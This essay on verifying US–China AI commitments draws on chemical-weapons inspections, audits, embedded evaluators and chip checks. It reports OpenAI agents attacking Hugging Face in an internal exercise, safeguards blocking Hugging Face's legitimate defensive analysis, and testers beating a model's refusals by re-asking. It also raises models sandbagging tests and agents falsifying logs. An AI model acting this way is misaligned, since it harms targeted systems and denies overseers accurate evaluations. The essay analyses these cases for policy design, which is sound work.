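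A written duty to notify would not make the other government respond, but a duty to acknowledge each notice within a few hours would make a refusal visible. Regular use would also help. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, mostly with harmless passages of text, so each side knew that the equipment worked and that someone was there to respond.

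## Check what companies do

Washington might use the incident channel to tell Beijing that an agent has stopped, that its developer has fixed the fault, and that no official ordered the intrusion. Washington would have only the developer's word for the first two claims, and Beijing would have only Washington's word for all three. Testing before release raises the same problem, because each government would have to trust tests it did not watch, at companies it does not supervise.

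The United States and China already accept outside checks on their private chemical companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 members, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants to check that nobody is making them there. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, so neither country has to admit the other's officials.

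### Why chemical companies let inspectors in

Negotiators of a chemical weapons treaty could not limit inspections to arsenals, because many civilian chemicals are also ingredients of weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. American companies therefore knew early on that a serious treaty would require inspections of their plants.

Chemical companies chose to help shape the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) collected the industry's statements from the 1997 ratification debate. According to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members had more than 90% of American capacity for basic chemicals, had by then backed the convention for over a decade. Companies helped write the rules on inspections and trade secrets, and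 the association tested them in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants (the number is from FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*). Governments ran trials too, and in February 1992 Australia submitted the results of one to the other negotiators. The trials let both sides learn what inspectors needed to see and what companies needed to hide before negotiators fixed the wording.

The companies also had money at stake. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and from April 2000 it banned all trade with them in one category. FAS's *Business backs the CWC* records that Fred Webber, the association's president, warned senators that staying out could cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales. Senators were still surprised that chemical companies were lobbying for a treaty that would subject them to inspections.

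AI developers have no comparable incentive. An American developer that refused foreign inspectors today would not lose access to any market. The two governments could encourage developers to volunteer by offering benefits such as faster export licences to companies that accept checks.

### What happens at a chemical plant

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and a few of their closest ingredients. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could help make weapons and have limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk. A fourth category covers sites that make none of these in large amounts but produce other organic chemicals with equipment that could be converted.

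Each year, companies with enough of this activity declare it to a national authority, a government office that passes the declarations to the OPCW. In the United States, the Commerce Department does much of this work. According to its *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a 1998 law lets the government require declarations from companies and access to their plants, and the department can obtain warrants. Its export-control bureau hosts and escorts the inspectors.

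China's office is in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, provinces also have their own offices, as do some cities and counties with large chemical industries. China issued its main regulations in 1995, two years before it ratified the convention, whereas the United States ratified first and legislated afterwards.

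At most ordinary plants, the inspectors give five days' notice and stay for up to one day. They check that the declaration is accurate, that the plant is commercial, that it has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting its products. The company can protect its trade secrets by covering equipment, switching off screens or offering another way to answer a question. The inspectors must keep what they learn confidential.

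American law goes further. The U.S. Code's *National security exception* lets the president refuse any inspection that he thinks could threaten national security. The Senate also insisted that no sample leave the country for analysis. If every member claimed these exceptions, inspectors could confirm much less. A similar clause in an AI agreement would give Beijing an obvious reason to write its own.

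### One visit in 25 years

At the end of 2024 the convention's members had 5,072 industrial sites open to inspection, and inspectors made 200 visits that year, according to OPCW (2025). At that rate, the average site would be inspected about once every 25 years, though the interval varies greatly with the danger of the chemicals.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average years between visits |
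|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other chemical production | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 25 |

Before the pandemic, the OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year. Returning to that number would shorten the average gap to 21 years. Britain wants to do this, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

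China has more declared sites than any other country. It declared 1,425 in 2015, about a quarter of the world total, but receives a much smaller share of inspections. In 2016, Chinese sites received 28 of 241 industrial inspections, or 12%. From 2018 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic, China (2023) counted 75 industrial inspections, about 9% of the OPCW's total.

The main reason is that no country has to accept more than 20 visits a year to its Schedule 3 and other general plants combined. Inspectors choose among these plants partly at random, favouring the more relevant ones. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) explains that when a country reaches its limit, the remaining visits go to other countries. China declared 1,387 such plants in 2015, so at 20 visits a year inspectors would need about 69 years to see them all.

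The American share is harder to establish because the OPCW's annual report does not break inspections down by country. Inspections of American companies began in 2000, and the Commerce Department's BIS, which escorts the inspectors, marked its 100th industry inspection around the start of 2009. That is roughly a dozen a year. If that pace has held, the United States receives about 6% of today's total.

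Even so, China treats its inspection record as a mark of good conduct. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to an official account in China Daily. Most of the others concerned chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. China also pays more than 20% of the OPCW's budget. Beijing therefore would not necessarily reject inspections of its companies on principle, at least where the inspectors are international and the rules apply to everyone.

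### What the inspections can and cannot establish

An ordinary chemical plant has about a 3% chance of being inspected in a given year. That may deter a company with a reputation to lose from diverting chemicals, but it would not stop a government that had decided to cheat. Declarations are also unreliable. For 2023, members declared 807 large transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and the exporter's and importer's figures did not match in 567 of them. Many of these mismatches may be innocent, but they make a suspicious one harder to spot.

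The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, but 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention, and the inspectors asked for fuller declarations at the end of 108. This suggests that most companies are honest, though many are careless with their declarations. The results are little evidence about sites that a government never declared.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave the OPCW a list of its chemical weapons sites. Under questioning, it amended the list 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and a substantial number of munitions. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had raised were still unresolved.

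The convention has a stronger tool for suspicions like these, the challenge inspection. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and only a three-quarters vote of its Executive Council can stop the inspection. The Reagan administration proposed a tougher version in 1984, but the United States retreated once its own officials and companies considered what foreigners might see. Under the final text, a government can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country and restrict what they see inside.

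No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one and found nothing would look foolish and might face a request in return. It might also have to reveal how it became suspicious. The United States uses its intelligence services to judge for itself whether each country complies, and treats international inspection as a supplement.

### Why the biological protocol failed in 2001

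The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to run a secret weapons programme. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would add inspectors. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. Countries would have had to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have visited some of these sites and investigated suspected breaches.

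On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador to the talks, Donald Mahley, rejected the whole approach. His government argued that the protocol would not detect cheating, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax and a small team can clean up before visitors arrive. It also said visits would expose the country's biodefence work and its companies' secrets, and that the text would weaken export controls. The talks collapsed, and in December the Bush administration tried to end the negotiators' mandate.

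The American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits for years, mainly because it feared theft. A chemical company's secrets usually lie in a process that fills a building, but a drug company may have spent years improving a microbe that fits in a vial. An inspector who took a sample could carry away the product. Companies also feared that the public would hear of a visit and assume they were making weapons. They were more willing to accept investigations of specific, well-founded suspicions.

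Supporters of the protocol had good answers to some of these objections. The company would have controlled what visitors saw, and nobody could have forced it to hand over a microbe. British officials had tried practice visits at commercial plants and thought that secrets could be protected. Drug makers already admitted safety regulators, including foreign ones, who saw far more. Supporters also said that declarations and visits would make it riskier to hide a weapons programme inside a legitimate factory, even if no single visit proved anything. They could point to Iraq, where UN inspectors used records of imported material for growing bacteria to help force the government to admit in 1995 that it had worked on biological weapons.

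The Iraqi example also supports the other side, because Iraq, as a defeated country, had to accept inspectors with powers the protocol would never have given them. The American objections also conflicted, since stricter visits would have caught more cheating but exposed more secrets, which is an example of Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

The US government had something to hide too. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that it had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts, to learn how easily a terrorist could do it. Other countries also objected to the text, so it might have failed even with American support.

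A replacement is still some way off. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby say they think the treaty is unlikely to be strengthened soon, but that any later attempt would need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals. China told other members in 2025 that it would support effective new measures, including possible legally binding ones.

### What carries over to AI

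Inspections would be easier for frontier AI than for the chemical industry in one respect, because there are fewer companies to visit. OPCW inspectors spent 2,223 working days on their 200 industry inspections in 2024. If the same effort went to a dozen frontier developers in the United States and China, none would have to wait 25 years for a visit, and each would get about 185 inspector-days a year, enough to keep one inspector there for most of the working year.

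A dozen companies are also few enough for a useful system of declarations. Each could tell its own government which models it was training, which it was already using internally, what dangerous abilities it had tested for, and who outside the company had checked. The two governments could exchange summaries.

The similarity to chemistry weakens after that. A chemical company declares the past year's production and its plans for the next, and this works because a plant changes slowly. An AI developer may alter a model or give its agents new tools in a week. An inspector who examined only released models would also have missed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in an internal exercise at the company.

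A model's weights are also more like the drug company's microbe than the chemical company's plant, because anyone who copies the file has the product, and the owner may not notice that it was copied. An evaluator who works through the developer's own computers does not need a copy of the file, but could still leave remembering the developer's training methods.

The United States and the Soviet Union once dealt with a similar worry by checking what left each other's factories. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules. For 13 years, the inspectors examined departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no general right to walk round the production lines.

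A developer's gate is the connection between its agents and the internet. Someone who could see which outside systems the agents had contacted through it, and when, could confirm many incident reports without learning how the company trains its models. Finding a dangerous ability that nobody had used yet would still require testing the model.

### Outside auditors

Illinois's SB 315 would legally require frontier developers to undergo outside audits, which companies only promise under the White House Accord. An audit law can settle what the accord leaves open, such as who counts as an independent auditor, how often audits take place and which officials read the results. California's legislators considered a similar requirement for their AI safety law but dropped it before passing the law in 2025.

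An auditor with access to staff and records could find out whether a company follows its own safety procedures, including those that never appear in a product. The board would learn the most, and state officials would learn whatever the law required the company to disclose. Beijing would have little reason to believe a favourable report, because an American firm would be checking an American company that normally pays the auditor and can replace it. Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese auditor's report on DeepSeek.

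Financial auditing shows one way to improve on this. For more than a decade China refused to let American regulators examine the Chinese accountants who audit companies listed in New York, citing state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. In August 2022 Beijing agreed to admit the regulators, who found serious faults in seven of the first eight audits they examined.

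The regulators checked the auditors' work, so they did not have to inspect the companies themselves. An AI agreement could similarly let each government review how the other's auditors reached their conclusions, or let a third country do so. But China gave way on accounting because its companies wanted American investors' money. The faults in the audits also show that auditors may perform poorly until someone checks their work.

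### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

AI changes weekly, so evaluators who work at a developer every day suit it better than an annual audit does. They could see models before release, follow how staff use agents internally and notice when people set aside a safety rule to meet a deadline. After an incident, they could read the original records while engineers still remembered what happened. Evaluators who stay for years may grow close to the people they are watching, so companies should rotate them.

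Beijing may not learn what the evaluators know, because a company that invites them can also limit what they say or end their access. They would be more convincing if American law protected their access and required them to report serious incidents to the government even when the company objected. Beijing would then know that a false account could reach it only if two groups with different employers agreed on it.

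That would still leave Beijing relying on Americans. Washington will not accept Chinese evaluators at OpenAI while it accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, and Beijing would hardly welcome Americans at DeepSeek. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused country from a challenge inspection team. An AI agreement with the same rule could draw evaluators from countries such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, though Beijing might object to evaluators from American allies, and few other countries have many people with the necessary skill.

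### Government testing institutes

A government institute has less commercial interest in a good result than an auditor does, and it can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, but it needs funding. CAISI, the American testing body, has about a sixth of its British counterpart's budget, so it can run some tests of its own but will depend on developers for much of its information. China has no central equivalent.

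Each government's institute would learn a great deal about its own country's models, but it is less clear what it could tell the other side. In 2025 CAISI tested several of DeepSeek's models and reported that they were behind American ones and much easier to hijack. Beijing could dismiss this as a rival promoting its own products, and it would have as much reason to doubt a CAISI report that an OpenAI model was safe. However, Chinese testers could repeat the tests themselves if the model had been released.

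Unreleased models need another arrangement, and chemical weapons inspection offers a good one. In 2024, experts from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons received soil and a grenade shell from Ukraine and sent samples to two laboratories in its approved network. The laboratories worked independently, and both found a riot-control agent. Laboratories must pass regular tests to stay in the network, and 30 laboratories in 25 countries currently qualify to analyse environmental samples.

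Washington and Beijing could let two approved institutes in different countries examine the same model through the developer's computers. To qualify, an institute might first have to find a fault deliberately planted in another model. Agreement between the institutes would be stronger evidence than either government's assurance.

The governments would also need to know that the company later used the same model that was tested. The developer could compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and give it to the testers. Checking the hash later would reveal a substitution without disclosing the weights. Changes to the model's tools or instructions can make a harmless model dangerous but would not change the hash, so the testers would have to record the tools and instructions separately.

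### Large computing sites

Inspectors could instead check the computing hardware. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the computing threshold in China's draft export rules, would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months, if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second. Those chips, with their cooling and other equipment, would draw about 45 megawatts. They would need a large building and a high-capacity power connection, which satellite images and electricity records can reveal.

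Inspectors could count the chips in a data center and measure the electricity they use, which would help check a declaration of how much computing power a company owns. These measurements would not show what the chips were doing, since the same data center can train a model one month and serve a bank's customers the next. The site often belongs to a cloud company, which would have to let inspectors near other customers' data.

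In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a compact record of the weights they are working on, and that the developer keep a full account of its training run. Inspectors would read the records from a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to check the account. A company could hide a large run only by keeping many chips out of the sample or falsifying the account convincingly.

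The method requires changes to the chips, and Beijing would have to trust those changes. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door. Washington would have the same doubts about records from Chinese chips. The method wouldn't help either government much with incidents, because an agent that breaks into a ministry uses a tiny share of a site's computing power. It is most useful for checking a limit on training, which is the promise the two governments are least likely to make soon.

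### Checks by invitation

For incidents, a narrower kind of inspection might be acceptable first. In the Ukrainian case, the government asked for help, and no one had to accept routine visits or win a vote. Before sending anything to a laboratory, the OPCW's experts checked when and where the digital files had been made and who had handled the samples.

Suppose China suspected that an American official had ordered an AI agent to attack one of its ministries. The United States could invite two examiners from countries acceptable to both sides to read the developer's logs at the company's offices. They would report only whether the logs supported the American account, without describing the company's methods. If the United States refused, China could take the refusal as evidence that an official had ordered the attack, though the United States might instead be protecting secrets unrelated to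 it.

Such an examination would work only if developers already kept the secure logs that the American agencies recommended in October. They could also give an outside body a hash of each day's logs. If an agent later falsified the logs, the examiners could at least detect the change.

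## Keep the promise as models spread through markets

A promise to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals can stop protecting people even if nobody breaks it. Examiners might confirm that OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and every other company named in an agreement have complied, but by then a company the agreement doesn't name may have published a model with the same ability.

The 1972 naval agreement covered any warship commanded by a commissioned officer of either navy, so a destroyer that joined the Soviet fleet in 1980 came under the rules on its first day at sea. A list of today's leading AI companies would not automatically cover new ones.

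The spread of models through markets matters most for a promise to keep dangerous models from non-state actors, and little for a promise about nuclear launch, because a start-up with a powerful model has no nuclear missiles.

### Six ways a dangerous ability can spread

| Route | What the new holder gets | Can anyone reverse it? | Who could close the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published open weights | The whole model | No | The developer before publication, or a government that requires permission to publish |
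| Distillation | A model that imitates the original | No, once the copier has the answers | The developer, by blocking suspicious accounts |
| Theft or leak | The whole model | Only if someone finds every copy | The developer and its cloud company, with help from intelligence agencies |
| Paid access | Use of the model, but no copy | Yes, by closing the account | The developer, or a government that orders it to act |
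| Rented computing abroad | The means to train or run a model | Partly, since the customer keeps any model it has trained | Cloud companies, the host country, and the country that controls the chips |
| New companies | Their own models, often built on open weights | Not in practice | Both governments, by writing rules that cover newcomers |

Either government could stop its own companies from releasing open models, but neither has shown much wish to. American companies publish them too, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value". An American negotiator who asked Beijing to stop such releases would be seeking a restriction that Washington does not impose on American companies.

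Distillation is harder to detect, because the copier can spread its questions to a closed model across many accounts. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen technology this way, according to *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. American officials have not yet punished any of them.

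A leak can be as hard to reverse as a deliberate release. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but other copies stayed in circulation.

Governments may be slow to act on rented computing, as the case of the Singapore company Megaspeed shows. Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and American investigators also suspect it of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Bessent said in November 2026 that his department and three others had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that the decision was Commerce's.

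New companies can build on existing models. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. An agreement that named Moonshot but not Anysphere would cover Kimi but not Composer 2.

### Why nuclear material is easier to contain

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A country needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant to produce even that much, and inspectors can weigh what it produces. If someone steals a kilogram, the owner's accounts will be a kilogram short. Governments can sometimes get material back. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Kazakhstan had inherited from the Soviet Union, and flew it to Oak Ridge.

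A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it leaves the original intact, and buying back one copy does not remove the others.

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya enrichment equipment and a bomb design, but Libya still had not enriched enough uranium for a weapon when it gave up its programme in 2003. AI weights serve as both design and material, because anyone who has them can run them on rented chips within hours. Governments can still count the chips, which helps explain why Washington concentrates on them.

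### How far open models trail closed ones

A restraint on the companies with the best closed models can work only until open models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap for each day by finding the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The average rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the earlier leading model. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months.

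The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

The gap was wider on simulated attacks against whole networks. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than another model seven months older, which had not been among the leaders, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the leaders on that test.

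AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up on cyber. But a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model on its cyber index in October 2026, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the two figures do not establish that the gap has widened again. Four to seven months is a reasonable working range.

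These figures measure time, which is a poor guide to danger. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, the American testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model on cyber at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest American models. In a joint test in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Moonshot's Kimi K3.

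The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing attack code. This is plausible because distillation can draw only on the answers a closed model gives, and American models refuse many requests for such code. If so, open developers may take longer than seven months to match Mythos.

But a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. When Firefox's developers repair a security flaw, the repair can become public before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such repairs to identify the flaws and write working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

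The measurements have biases in both directions. Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure may be too low, because open developers seem to tune their models more for public tests and closed developers sometimes keep their best models private. AISI made little effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have underestimated them. Its simulated networks also lack active defenders. It tested only cyber skills, so the same delay may not apply to help with biological weapons.

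### A promise that lapses before the signing

Suppose that on 1 January the leading AI companies' closed models first become able to carry out a complete attack on a corporate network. The United States and China immediately start negotiating a promise that these companies will keep this ability from criminals. According to Sullivan, the two countries took more than a year to agree on the single sentence about nuclear control in 2024, so assume this promise takes 12 months.

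If open models trail by four months, criminals can download one with the ability in May, eight months before the two presidents sign. If the delay is seven months, they can download one in August. The table compares other timetables, including the ten-month delay at the top of AISI's range for 2025.

| Open models catch up after | Promise takes effect after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
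|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month of protection | 2 months too late | 8 months too late |
| 7 months | 4 months of protection | 1 month of protection | 5 months too late |
| 10 months | 7 months of protection | 4 months of protection | 2 months too late |

Twelve months may be too pessimistic, since the incident channel went from the Beijing summit in May 2026 to the September texts in only about four months. But those texts did not define an incident, and a promise to withhold a dangerous ability would need much more detail. It would probably also require a US reporting or licensing law, which would add to the delay.

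A restraint that covers only the leading companies would therefore help for a few months at best, and after that it could do harm. Criminals would already have the ability, but the named companies would still be withholding it, perhaps from hospitals and power companies that could use it to find their own weaknesses. The named companies would also lose customers to companies outside the agreement, and would have good reason to ask their governments to release them from it.

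### The Chinese model that helped Hugging Face

Hugging Face learned in July that defenders can have trouble using closed models, which run on their makers' computers. To investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, it first tried leading American closed models. Its staff needed to give them real attack commands and malicious code, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone launching one. The company complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". It used GLM-5.2 for the analysis instead.

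Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, takes the incident as a warning against treating every Chinese model as a threat. He accepts that Chinese models compete with American ones and could contain back doors. But if Washington had banned them, an American company would have had only the models that refused to help. He wants officials to judge particular uses of a model and to rely on tests designed by people who defend real networks.

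The opposing case starts from the same lack of restrictions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that open models remain far behind on safety, and that no company can enforce safeguards on weights people have downloaded. AISI's experience supports this. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped develop attacks without refusing.

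Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with the open V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. A gang that could not afford many attempts with a closed model could make dozens with an open one.

Sherman is right that a ban would have hurt Hugging Face, but his example is better evidence of badly designed American safeguards than of a need for Chinese technology. Developers could check the identity of security teams in advance and give them a less restricted model. Anthropic already does something similar with Mythos, through a programme that MacCarthy and Schonander say has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. But such access takes time to arrange, and a company under attack may need help the same day.

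The episode is also only weak evidence that interdependence will help the two governments cooperate. Hugging Face did not need permission from Z.ai or Beijing to use GLM-5.2, and neither could have stopped it. Hugging Face could therefore rely on the model in an emergency, but for the same reason nobody could take it away from an attacker.

### American curbs on chips and Chinese models

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the rental of computing power abroad. It had already restricted sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The new rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

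Chip sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and VOA puts it at about 330 more advanced chips. Sellers also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

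The limit is low enough to obstruct the training of a frontier model. About 32,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months; 750 would take more than ten years. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A server with eight or sixteen modern chips can run many large open models, so a criminal who has downloaded one can easily stay below the limit. He may also be in a country that the rule doesn't cover.

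The rule could help a joint promise if it slowed Chinese developers and open models took longer to catch up as a result. In the example above, a delay of seven months instead of four would give negotiators three more months. A dispute over chips could easily use up that time. China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in response. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the curbs among the things that could test the limits of the US–China détente.

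Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who favours tighter controls, thinks they would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", MacCarthy and Schonander report. Events have not proved him wrong so far, since Xi still called for more coordination on AI risks when he was in Shenzhen three days later. But he offered no new commitment, and it is too early to know whether the curbs made him less willing to give one.

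The information that data centres must now collect might be more useful than the limit itself. Data centres could use it to spot customers with links to terrorism as well as those with Chinese owners. Washington could share warnings about such customers with Beijing, though the rule does not provide for this. The two governments could also agree on what to look for when screening customers in chip sales. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the department agreed in January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, on conditions that include customer screening by the Chinese buyer.

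Officials have also discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters reported on 18 November that the Treasury and the White House science office were considering the idea, but could not establish whether it was gaining support. The requirement could affect many companies. Airbnb runs a customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and the three most heavily used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese.

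The plan would do little for a joint promise, because it aims to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. Criminals would not comply, and Beijing would see it as another attempt to hold back its industry. The plan could be more useful if it instead had operators of essential services keep a private record of every powerful model they ran, American or Chinese. Officials could then warn them quickly when someone found a back door or other fault. China could require the same of its own operators without singling out American products.

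### Write a promise that lasts longer

The best remedy is for drafters to define which developers are covered by reference to what their models can do. Computing power is the easiest measure, and both California's law and China's draft export rules use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but such thresholds go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 took perhaps 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2025. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published about six months later, took around 1% as many and scored about the same. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even a large error would leave Kimi K2.5 far below a threshold that Grok 4 exceeded. Limiting the number of parameters instead would let developers design models to fall just under the limit, as ChinaTalk points out.

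Tests of dangerous abilities would be better. A coverage clause might read:

> This promise applies to every developer in a Party's territory whose model reaches the level set in the Annex, including developers founded after the Parties signed. Each developer shall test a model before release, including the first publication of its weights. The Parties shall review the Annex every three months, and within 14 days of learning that a model with open weights has reached that level.

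This clause would cover Anysphere as well as OpenAI, but someone would still have to identify new developers. Cloud companies could report customers that rent enough computing power to train or substantially alter a large model. Developers might also train their models to do badly on the tests, so the two governments should change the tests often and let institutes in other countries run some of them.

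The review has to be quick. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, but members took until June 2020 to bring in controls on Novichok nerve agents, 27 months after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. Two governments should be able to move faster than the convention's 193 members, but they would still need to let officials amend the annex without renegotiating the agreement. American law would also have to refer to the current annex or give a regulator power to update its own list.

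The emergency review should also consider whether to end a restraint. Once an open model has the restrained ability, the two governments could let the leading companies offer it more widely, starting with defenders. If the open model still lacks the most dangerous part of that ability, they could narrow the restraint to that part.

A promise to act together against criminals would last longer than one about particular models. In May 2026 Bessent spoke of a protocol to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". That goal is impossible for open models once they are published. The governments could instead promise to preserve evidence, answer each other's requests quickly and arrest people who use AI to attack hospitals or power grids in either country. These duties would apply whichever model the attackers used and however they obtained it. They would be hardest to enforce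 against hackers who also work for one of the governments, which is the problem that weakened the 2015 promise on commercial theft.

Either country can improve its defences without a promise from the other. AISI describes the delay before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Firefox's developers, for example, can use the best closed models to find flaws, and can shorten the wait between publishing a repair and delivering the update. Once users in both countries have installed the update, GLM-5.3's $1,000 attack no longer works on them. Defences against biological attack, such as vaccines, take much longer to build, so a restraint on dangerous biological abilities could be worth having even if it lasted only a few months.
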